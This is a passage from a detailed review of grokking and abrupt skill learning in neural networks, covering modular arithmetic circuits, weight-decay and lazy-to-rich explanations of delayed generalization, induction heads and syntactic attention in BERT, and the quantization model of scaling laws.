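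Four more runs with different seeds learned the same method, but each used three or four frequencies, and these differed between runs. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how the starting weights can determine which frequencies a network uses. They proved that in a simpler two-layer network, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the two layers grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate.

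The method also appears outside transformers trained in the usual way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that grokked addition with pictures of numbers and used the same trigonometric identities. The learning rule can affect how many frequencies a network relies on. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks with standard training needed 6.7 frequencies to recover 95 per cent of their test accuracy, compared with 9.3 for networks with a different learning rule.

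This evidence concerns what the trained network computes. Waves can solve modular addition, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that this does not mean that training must discover them.

### Three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they defined two progress measures to look for traces of it throughout training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the network's scores and calculated the loss from those. This loss is low if the addition circuit gives the right answers by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and calculated the loss on the training sums. This loss is low if the network can answer those sums from memory, and it rises as the answers come to depend on the circuit.

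| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves hardly move while the network gradually switches from memorized answers to the circuit. It still fails on new sums because the memorizing components interfere with the circuit's scores. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved before ordinary test accuracy did. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorizing components, so the jump has more to do with their removal than with the circuit's formation.

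Weight decay seems to help build the circuit as well as clear away the memorized answers. The sum of the squared weights already falls during circuit formation, and in a run without weight decay the excluded loss never rose. That run was much shorter than Power and colleagues' million steps, so it does not rule out a circuit that forms very slowly without weight decay. Several theories try to explain why training eventually favours the circuit and why this happens so late.

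### Gradual underneath?

The three phases are the best evidence that a sudden gain in performance can follow from gradual changes inside a network. But the researchers built their measures from the five key frequencies they found in the finished network, then applied them to earlier checkpoints. At those checkpoints, nobody could have known which frequencies the network would end up using.

They partly answered this objection by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, which gave broadly similar curves. This version still requires knowing that the solution consists of frequencies, though not which ones the network will end up using.

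Another weakness of the restricted loss is that its filter combines scores from all 12,769 sums, so the filtered score for a new sum depends partly on the scores for training sums, which the network already gets right. This could lower the restricted loss even for a network that had only memorized. But the restricted loss was still high when memorization was complete, so the filter cannot have produced the later improvement by itself.

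The internal measures show continuous progress before the jump, but that progress is also uneven. The restricted loss curve bends at about the point where the test loss starts to drop, and the weights concentrate on a few frequencies much faster during cleanup than before it.

Cleanup also doesn't explain every sudden drop in loss. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, with new sums at every step, so it had almost no chance to memorize anything. Training and test loss fell together, without grokking, but the loss on individual digits of the answer still dropped abruptly, at different times. The network had no memorized solution to clear away, so these drops must have another cause. The delay in grokking and the speed of the eventual improvement may therefore need separate explanations.

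What researchers see inside a network also depends on how they arrange the data. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) demonstrates this with modular multiplication, which can be rewritten as addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Every number from 1 to 6 is therefore a power of 3, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents.

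Sivasankar recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each answer in 60 networks. He then listed the answers in order of their exponents, in numerical order and in random orders, and measured how many neurons shared the same main frequency in each order. The measure reached its threshold first in exponent order in all 60 networks. Untrained networks already scored higher in exponent order, but when every order had to rise by the same amount, exponent order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each modulus.

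For two of the three moduli, the pattern usually appeared between memorization and generalization. In the other orders, it often became visible only after the network had generalized. A researcher using ordinary numerical order would probably have concluded that the neurons organized themselves after generalization. A flat internal measure is therefore poor evidence that nothing is changing, unless there is good reason to think it measures the right thing.

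An early change is not necessarily a sign of the new circuit, because anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking. Sivasankar points out that memorization preceded generalization in all 179 of his runs that grokked, and by a wider average margin than his own measure did. When the neurons became organized also barely predicted when a run would generalize, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Sivasankar has withdrawn his earlier claim that this organization causes grokking. The restricted loss is stronger evidence than timing alone, because it tests whether the unfinished circuit can produce right answers.

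### Attempts to see the jump coming

Nanda and colleagues could follow progress towards generalization but could not predict when it would happen. All five of their main runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400 and then took different amounts of time to generalize. In 2026 several researchers looked for early signs that a network would generalize, mostly without using knowledge of the solution it would learn.

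*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) examined how the network represents cases outside the training data. It compared the distance between representations of cases with different answers to the spread among those with the same answer. Across eight seeds of modular multiplication, this measure signaled generalization an average of 950 steps in advance, in runs that generalized between steps 4,200 and 5,900. Memorizing the training data cannot raise the measure directly, so it is less open to Sivasankar's objection. But it also measures generalization, more sensitively than accuracy does, so the early signal may partly mean that generalization has already begun.

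The warning came before generalization when data were scarce, but not when the training set covered 40 or 50 per cent of the table. It was also imprecise, with accuracy 200 steps later ranging from 7 to 99 per cent across five seeds. Golwala also cut weight decay to a tenth when the warning came, which delayed generalization from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average. That fits the idea that a network with a well-developed circuit still needs cleanup. However, the experiment used only three seeds and did not test whether the same cut at another time would cause a similar delay.

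Warning systems for grokking can raise many false alarms. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the right answers on 100 training cases. They fitted a simple linear model to the changes over short stretches of training and treated a poor fit as a warning. On 17 new runs, their measure ranked a run that grokked above one that did not 93 per cent of the time. The alarm rule they had chosen in advance caught four of the five runs that grokked but also went off in six of the twelve that did not, so most of its alarms were false. The median lead was 1,068 steps, with a 95 per cent interval from 142 to 2,426. On another set of seeds, the same rule caught no grokking runs.

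Some signals come too early to help much in predicting when a network will generalize. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) updated a network with two small batches of data in both orders and measured how far apart the resulting parameters were. A large difference means the loss surface is strongly curved. Xu tested this on two tasks besides modular arithmetic, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Whenever the signal was detectable, it came before generalization. In the slowest run on the command task, the signal came at step 3,000 and generalization at step 115,000.

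However, in all three runs on the bracket task with the same learning rate, the signal appeared at step 200, while generalization came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In Xu's work on modular arithmetic, curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok. Interventions gave somewhat better evidence of a causal role. Suppressing the updates associated with the signal delayed or prevented generalization on all three tasks, but amplifying the signal had no effect on modular arithmetic.

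*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), by contrast, reports that grokking can be reliably predicted from a fall in how widely a network's representations spread over different directions. It also reports that disrupting this fall delays grokking. Like most of this work, it concerns small networks on algorithmic tasks, where researchers already know that a general rule exists.

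### Changes after the jump

A network's internals may keep changing long after its test accuracy has risen. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured the effective rank of the weights that represent the input numbers, which is roughly how many independent directions those weights use. In simple networks without attention, the effective rank when accuracy jumped was typically three to five times its final value. On modular addition, the networks that generalized fastest went from about 50 directions at the jump to about 7 at the end of training. In transformers, the effective rank at the jump was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. After the jump, the weights took at least 10,000 more steps to settle in the simple networks and a median of about 27,000 in the transformers.

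The timing of this compression also depends on the architecture. In Truong's comparison, which used few seeds, a transformer had completed 87 per cent of the compression by the time it generalized. With layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network, the figure was 25 per cent. Both networks grokked, so the accuracy curve alone would not have shown the difference.

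Compression was not necessary for the simple networks to give nearly perfect answers. Truong controlled the overall size of their weights. At the smallest size, accuracy levelled off at about 99 per cent, while the effective rank was 46 at the moment of the jump and then stayed near 42. At a slightly larger size, the rank was 48 at the jump and eventually fell to about 12.

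## Why does generalization come so late in grokking?

Nanda and colleagues showed that the circuit for modular addition grows gradually, but they did not show why it takes thousands of epochs. Once a network has memorized its training data, the training loss is close to zero, so it produces only small updates. An explanation of grokking has to identify what keeps changing the network after that point and why the change is so slow.

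### Weights that shrink slowly

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, looked at the overall size of the weights. They measured it by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and trained networks while holding the norm at different values. With a small norm, the networks could not fit the training data. With a larger one they always could, but they generalized well only within a limited range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorize its data while still far outside that range. Weight decay then shrinks the norm from its starting value w₀ as

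w(t) = w₀e^(−γt),

where γ is the strength of the decay. Reaching the critical norm w_c takes ln(w₀/w_c)/γ steps, so halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

This recipe also produced grokking outside arithmetic. For handwritten digits, the researchers cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. On 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted the training data within about 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000, and the improvement was less sharp than in arithmetic. Keeping the weight norm small almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task.

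Networks trained on modular arithmetic show grokking even when their starting weights are of ordinary size. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents the numbers. A disorderly representation needs larger weights than an orderly one, so starting weights of ordinary size are too large for the solution that generalizes.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that weight decay determines which of two circuits the network ends up using, one that memorizes or one that applies the rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger scores with the same weight norm. Larger scores for the right answers lower the loss, while weight decay penalizes large weights, so training eventually favours the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. In a simulation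 with lookup tables in place of circuits, the delay vanished when both tables were learned equally fast. When the generalizing table was less efficient, the simulation never generalized.

A memorizing circuit has to store each additional training case, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows, while a circuit that applies the rule can stay the same. Varma and colleagues confirmed this difference by comparing networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorized, with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size.

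This led to the surprising prediction that a network that had generalized would stop doing so if it was trained further on a small enough subset of its data, which the researchers called ungrokking. To test this, they trained a network on every sum modulo 113 and then continued training on a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums collapsed to near zero, although the network had seen no new data that could have overwritten what it had learned. The final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory also predicted.

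The theory also allowed for semi-grokking, a late rise to only partial accuracy when the memorizing and generalizing circuits are about equally efficient. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six ended this way. This is weaker evidence, because the six might have generalized fully with more training, as other runs did after millions of epochs at partial accuracy. The theory does not explain why the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

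### Grokking while the weights grow

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found a counterexample to both accounts. Their two-layer network grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and its weight norm rose during training. They suggest that the network at first trains "lazily", combining features that its random starting weights happen to provide. Its output then follows the approximation

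f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where x is the input, w₀ now stands for the full list of starting weights, and ∇f measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Such a network can fit the training data with features that suit the task badly. It generalizes later, when the features themselves change, which researchers call "rich" learning.

The paper's main example is a function that squares one weighted sum of D inputs. To learn it, a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns its features needs about D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constants. Grokking can occur when the number of examples is between those amounts, which is enough only for a network that learns its features.

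Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. With a larger α, smaller changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features change later. Lowering α removed the delay on handwritten digits, even with the same large starting weights. It also removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Raising weight decay fivefold in that transformer had the same effect, and then raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 restored the delay. Large starting weights may therefore delay generalization by keeping training lazy, and weight decay may shorten the delay by ending that phase. But the transformer stopped following the lazy approximation early in training and still grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a switch from lazy to rich learning is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

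Deeper networks often fail to grok without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this failure to the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Once every training answer is right, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss without changing any answer. After memorization, the weight updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the scores, especially in the output layers, so training mostly made the network more confident.

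Eventually this can halt learning altogether. When a wrong answer's score is about 16 below the right one's, its exponential is roughly a ten-millionth as large. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number that small doesn't change the sum. When this happens to all the wrong answers, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the right answer's score no longer produces an update.

The researchers tested the explanation with two changes. Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly let networks grok without weight decay, while their weight norm rose. Removing the part of each update that only rescales the weights made networks generalize without the usual delay, in one case reaching 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps. The delay also depends on how the numbers are presented. When the network received each number as a random string of 14 binary digits, instead of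 through its own separate input, training and test accuracy rose together.

A falling weight norm cannot be necessary for grokking, since networks in both studies grokked while it rose. Weight decay still speeds up grokking in most experiments, and under the four explanations it could bring the norm into the right range, favour the efficient circuit, disturb the fixed features or limit the scores. Raising weight decay may do all of these at once, so a shorter delay does not show which one mattered. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear. Changing α is a more precise test, but it also enlarges the scores that go into the softmax.

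Some of the accounts can be combined. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the network quickly reaches a lazy solution, then drifts slowly among solutions that all fit the training data, and weight decay triggers or accelerates this drift. Varma and colleagues also suspect that gradient descent slightly favours efficient circuits even without weight decay, which would explain why grokking is possible but slow in that case. Ungrokking is still the best evidence for their account, because they predicted it before anyone had looked for it.

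### How long does the delay last?

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, set out to train small networks in 384 configurations on modular addition and division. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. For those runs, the number of steps until test accuracy passed 95 per cent was roughly

T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

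where H is the network's width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width cuts it by only 17 per cent. The formula accounts for 73 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of T.

The square law probably fails near the smallest workable training set. It predicts that training on 25 per cent of the table instead of 30 makes generalization 1.45 times slower, whereas the results of Power and colleagues imply a factor of five to eight. Power and colleagues used a different task and a transformer, but Kataria's fit also leaves out the runs that had not generalized by the cutoff, which would make a steep rise look flatter. The cutoff also weakens Kataria's conjecture that weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalization however long training lasts. Many runs below that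 value did generalize within the 150,000 steps allowed, and some of the others might have done so later.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a delay proportional to

ln(V_mem/V_post)/(ηλ),

where V_mem and V_post are the squared weight norms after memorization and after generalization. This has the same form as the estimate in *Omnigrok*. In their experiments, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate, a stronger dependence than Kataria found. Part of the difference may arise because Kataria counted from the start of training and so included the time spent memorizing. At the moment of memorization, their method could predict the remaining delay with an average error of 35 per cent. The law applies only to training with weight decay, so it does not cover the cases in which the norm rises.

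Network size affects memorization and generalization differently. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long small transformers took to generalize on modular division. To isolate the speed of memorization, they also timed models of the same sizes on an equal amount of data with random answers. The smaller models generalized in less time than they would have needed to memorize, and showed no delay even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. As the models grew, memorization sped up more than generalization, and grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal.

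For ten prime moduli between 97 and 139, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.99, but the predictions were typically 48 per cent too high. Song and Ye also extended their fitted curves to larger tables, and these predicted that no model size would grok with all ten seeds above a modulus of about 168. Some sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199. They counted any delay as grokking, however short, so their method predicts where a delay first appears, not where it becomes long.

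### A sharp rise from a smooth error

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, showed that a model can grok without any circuit or feature forming inside it. Their model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and learns to copy another model of the same kind. Its outputs are continuous numbers, so the researchers counted an answer as right if its squared error was below a tolerance ε. If L is the average squared error, the accuracy is

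erf(√(ε/2L)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. Accuracy reaches 95 per cent when L has fallen to ε/4.

The training examples cover some directions in the input space better than others. The model quickly corrects its errors in the well-covered directions and is slow to correct the rest. The remaining errors hardly affect the training loss, but they count fully in the test loss, which is measured on new examples. Late in training, both losses fall at the same exponential rate, apart from a slowly changing factor, and the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)², where r is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples.

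Suppose there are 81 inputs and 100 examples. Then r is 0.81, its square root is 0.9, and the test loss is 100 times the training loss. Assume for simplicity that both losses fall tenfold every 1,000 steps after the late phase begins, and that the tolerance is 0.001.

| Step | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 25% | 1 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 68% | 0.1 | 8% |
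| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.00001 | 100% | 0.001 | 68% |
| 4,000 | 0.000001 | 100% | 0.0001 | 99.8% |

The test loss fell by the same factor in every interval, even though the model appears to have memorized the training data with little understanding at step 2,000 and to have discovered the rule by step 4,000. Nothing special happened when the loss crossed the tolerance. With a tolerance 100 times stricter, the same rise in accuracy would come 2,000 steps later.

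The gap between the two losses is real, even though the transition isn't sudden. This gap depends strongly on the amount of data. According to the formula Levi and colleagues derive for the delay, using 3.24 times as much data, which lowers r from 0.81 to 0.25, makes the delay about 83 times shorter. With fewer examples than input dimensions, the model never generalizes perfectly, because some directions are missing from the training data.

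Kumar and colleagues found a similar artifact in one of the tasks from *Omnigrok*, in which a nonlinear network learns to copy another network's outputs. Training and test loss fell together, and the accuracy curve showed grokking with some tolerances but not others. This undermines one of the demonstrations in *Omnigrok* and one of their own, since they had used the same task to show the effect of α. They therefore recommend looking for grokking in the loss. The original modular arithmetic experiments show grokking by this stricter test. Measuring their accuracy doesn't require a tolerance, and in Power and colleagues' million-step run the test loss rose for a long time before it fell, whereas in the linear model it falls throughout.

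Generalization can be genuinely delayed even in a linear model. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, so each answer is either right or wrong. Late in training, the cases nearest the boundary dominate the updates. If one group has more of these cases, they can push the boundary away from its best position. This shift matters less as the weights grow, but the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so recovery is slow. Because this linear model cannot learn new features, a genuine delay in accuracy does not prove that a model has found a new way of representing the task.

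### Grokking outside neural networks

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict new cases from their similarity to known ones. They also produced it in linear regression, but only in a contrived setting with two training points, three misleading extra inputs and starting weights that gave the useful input almost no influence. Neither kind of model grokked without a penalty for complexity. They propose that grokking can occur in any model whose training is guided by both error and complexity. In an experiment with a small neural network trained on arithmetic tasks, the delay before generalization grew roughly exponentially with the number of irrelevant random inputs added.

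Mallinar and colleagues describe the closest match to the original effect in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024). Their Recursive Feature Machines repeatedly fit a model, measure which combinations of inputs its output is most sensitive to, and emphasize those combinations in the next round. On modular arithmetic, test accuracy began to improve long after training accuracy had reached 100 per cent. According to Prieto and colleagues, neither the training loss nor the test loss predicted the change. Meanwhile the features gradually formed a pattern of blocks in which each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports that Mallinar and colleagues proved that such features carry out a Fourier method like the one in Nanda's transformer.

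These machines have no network weights for weight decay to shrink and do not learn by gradient descent. Their behaviour best fits the idea that late changes in features cause grokking. The gradual change underlying the jump is in their features, not in the loss. Features may not cause the delay in every neural network, since weight decay and numerical errors can also change its length.

### Does grokking happen in ordinary training?

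Liu and colleagues needed small datasets and unusually large starting weights to produce grokking on images and film reviews. When they trained on the full set of reviews, training and test errors depended on the weight norm in much the same way, without the mismatch that leads to grokking. Kumar and colleagues say grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because training and test loss then fall together. A language model that sees most of its text only a few times is closer to having unlimited data than a network that repeats a few thousand sums for 10,000 epochs.

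Language also requires many different circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect these circuits to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, but their explanation of sharp grokking requires two distinct groups with none in between.

Some evidence comes from tasks closer to ordinary use. Song and Ye cite a 2024 study by Wang and others, in which transformers had to combine or compare invented facts. Prieto and colleagues cite work by Humayun and others, who found that late in training, networks can become more robust to inputs designed to fool them. But the invented facts are still an artificial dataset, and greater robustness is not the same as learning to answer ordinary new cases.

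Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report the first evidence of grokking in the practical pretraining of language models. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of several specialized subnetworks. Different groups of training data grokked at different times, not all at once across the model. Even after the training loss had levelled off, the routes through the subnetworks became more similar between examples and more regular from layer to layer. Measures of these routes, which needed no test data, tracked performance on other tasks.

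This is a looser sense of grokking than in modular arithmetic, where the training and test cases follow the same known rule. A language model that has memorized one group of texts is still learning from others, and its benchmark performance may improve because of those other texts. The changes in routing could accompany that improvement without causing it. Continuing to train a copy of the model on the memorized group alone would help separate the two explanations, because any later improvement could not come from other texts.

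## Do language models learn single skills in sudden steps during training?

Grokking requires a network to see the same training examples many times, but a language model can also learn abruptly from text it has never seen. Its loss on one kind of prediction stays flat for a while, then drops on both training text and new text. Such drops usually don't show up in the average loss over all text, because most skills matter for only a small share of tokens. Researchers have studied two drops large enough to be visible in the overall loss curve, one related to copying and the other to grammar.

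### Copying what came next

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again later. At the second "Mrs", the head attends to the token that followed the first one and makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation. The representation of "Dursley" then includes the fact that it came after "Mrs", so the induction head can find it by searching for tokens that came after "Mrs". This works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence.

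Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which shows how much a model benefits from more preceding text. This is a broader definition than learning a task from examples. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, as a geometric average. For large models, the rise took up only 1 to 2 per cent of training.

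Induction heads formed during the same part of training, and the training loss curve had a small bump. The models also began to make the mistakes one would expect from induction heads. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted another "Dursley".

The heads and the improvement could still have a common cause, such as the layers starting to work together. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that a head could match tokens by what preceded them without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise gained little from longer texts, now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

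The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers did not remove heads from their largest models and had only 15 checkpoints for them. Other mechanisms may take over later in training, even if the score stays the same. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), for instance, distinguishes induction heads from function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate.

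Simpler models make it easier to see what changes during the drop in loss. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the training of a minimal model in terms of 19 quantities. Three of them grew larger than the rest, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head formed slightly sooner, so it did not need the other 16 to change. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on a small artificial task also fell suddenly as induction heads formed. But Barez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that many heads develop the behaviour gradually and that their combined effect causes the sharp drop.

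### Grammar in BERT

Google's language model BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. During training, some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT from three random seeds and measured how often each word's strongest attention went to a grammatical neighbour. This share rose abruptly at the start of a steep drop in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Later in the same drop, accuracy jumped on a grammar test in which the model must, for example, give "These patients do respect themselves" a higher probability than "These patients do respect himself".

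Both measures have thresholds, so Chen and colleagues replaced them with two continuous measures, which were the amount of attention on grammatical neighbours and the relative probability of the correct sentence. The jumps remained, and they also remained when the horizontal axis showed how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. This rules out larger training steps at that point as the explanation.

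The researchers then added a term to the training loss that either penalized or rewarded attention to grammatical neighbours. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

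When the penalty applied throughout training, neither jump clearly occurred, and the gap on the grammar test widened to 13 points by step 300,000. This is better evidence than timing alone that syntactic attention helps BERT learn grammar. But syntactic attention isn't the whole explanation, since the penalized models still did better than guessing and the rewarded ones did no better than ordinary BERT. Across 25 other BERT runs, the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammar scores. The loss on hidden words also rose under the penalty, so the penalty may have disrupted attention that is useful for other purposes.

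Whether the jump happens depends on what the network has already learned. Penalized models improved early, from about step 6,000, by relying more on distant words. Syntactic attention still jumped, and sooner than usual, when Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty before that point, but it never jumped when they lifted it much later.

### The probability of one token

Some skills have no visible effect on the overall loss, so researchers have to test for them individually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* runs such tests on the Pythia models whose success at continuing a repeated list of numbers varied with the seed. The models also had to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continue a numbered list, and choose the right person in a sentence with two names.

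When a model learned one of these tasks, the probability of the correct token stayed low for a long time and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so the jump cannot have come from the way answers were graded. Larger models also learned the three other tasks earlier on average.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the last checkpoint before a jump with the first one after it. They gave both the same prompt, then inserted the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one, changing nothing else. They first did this one head at a time to find the 16 heads with the largest effect. Inserting those 16 together brought out most of the ability, a small share of the 384 heads in the largest of these models. On the list of numbers, one of the heads attended to the previous token and another to the token that had to be copied,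 the same two roles as in an induction head.

So the earlier checkpoint must already have had most of what it needed apart from the attention patterns. But it came only 1,000 training steps before the later one, so the experiment doesn't show how long the other parts had been in place.

The checkpoints are also too far apart to show how sudden the jumps were. Pythia's 143,000 training steps cover about 300 billion tokens, so the 1,000 steps between checkpoints cover about 2 billion. That is almost the whole window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. A probability that rose steadily between two checkpoints would look the same as one that rose within ten steps.

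A model learned to copy on different prompts at different training steps, not in a single moment. Still, the important heads overlapped between prompts about five times as much as expected by chance. The researchers suggest that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn when to copy at different times for different prompts.

They used artificial tasks to investigate why attention patterns take so long to learn. In one, a single-layer transformer read 16 bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss fell in a series of jumps. In the jump they examined, two attention heads learned together which three bits mattered for one of the outputs. When they biased the model's attention towards the right bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In another task, a model had to work out how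 a row of coloured cells changed from one moment to the next. With 512 cells in a row, it made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but with a similar bias in its attention it started learning after about 100.

More attention heads led to lower loss on both tasks, possibly because each head learns a useful pattern separately. That could explain why larger language models acquire skills earlier. But the patterns in these tasks depend only on position, while an induction head has to respond to the text's content. It is also unclear whether the Pythia results apply to more complex skills or to models with over a billion parameters.

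### How steps add up to a smooth curve

Chen and colleagues found that an average can hide sudden steps. When they suppressed syntactic attention in BERT, the model's use of contexts of different lengths improved in separate jumps, starting with the longest, while its overall loss fell smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that the smooth scaling laws of language models also come from averaging over many separate steps. They assume that a model learns each skill completely or not at all, that it learns the most frequently needed skills first, and that these frequencies follow a power law.

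Suppose that text requires skill k with a frequency proportional to 1/k², so the second skill comes up a quarter as often as the first and the tenth a hundredth as often. Suppose also that every token requires one skill, and that the loss on a token is 1 before the model learns that skill and 0 afterwards. Once the model has learned n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + …

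This sum is close to the area under the curve 1/x² from n onwards, which is 1/n. The frequencies have to add up to 1, so the constant of proportionality is about 0.61.

| Skills learned | Remaining loss | Share of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

The total loss follows a power law, falling to about a tenth when the model learns ten times as many skills. When the model learns its 101st skill, the loss on the tokens that require it drops from 1 to 0, but the total loss falls by only 1 per cent.

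Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network ten times as large can hold ten times as many skills. They also assume that a skill that comes up half as often takes twice as long to learn. In this example, the nth skill takes n² times as long as the first, so training has to last four times as long to double the number of skills and halve the loss. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), their model predicts the effect of size accurately but usually underestimates the effect of training time. The paper's alternative, in which the nth skill takes only n times as long as the first, seems closer to published scaling laws for training time.

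Michaud and colleagues first tested their idea on an artificial dataset of 500 parity problems, some of which appeared more often than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different problems, while the overall loss fell smoothly. This shows that steps can produce a scaling law when the data consists of separate skills, but ordinary text may not have that structure.

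The results for language were less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on more than one skill. That could be true, but this explanation could fit almost any gradual curve if it allows enough skills per token. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be chance.

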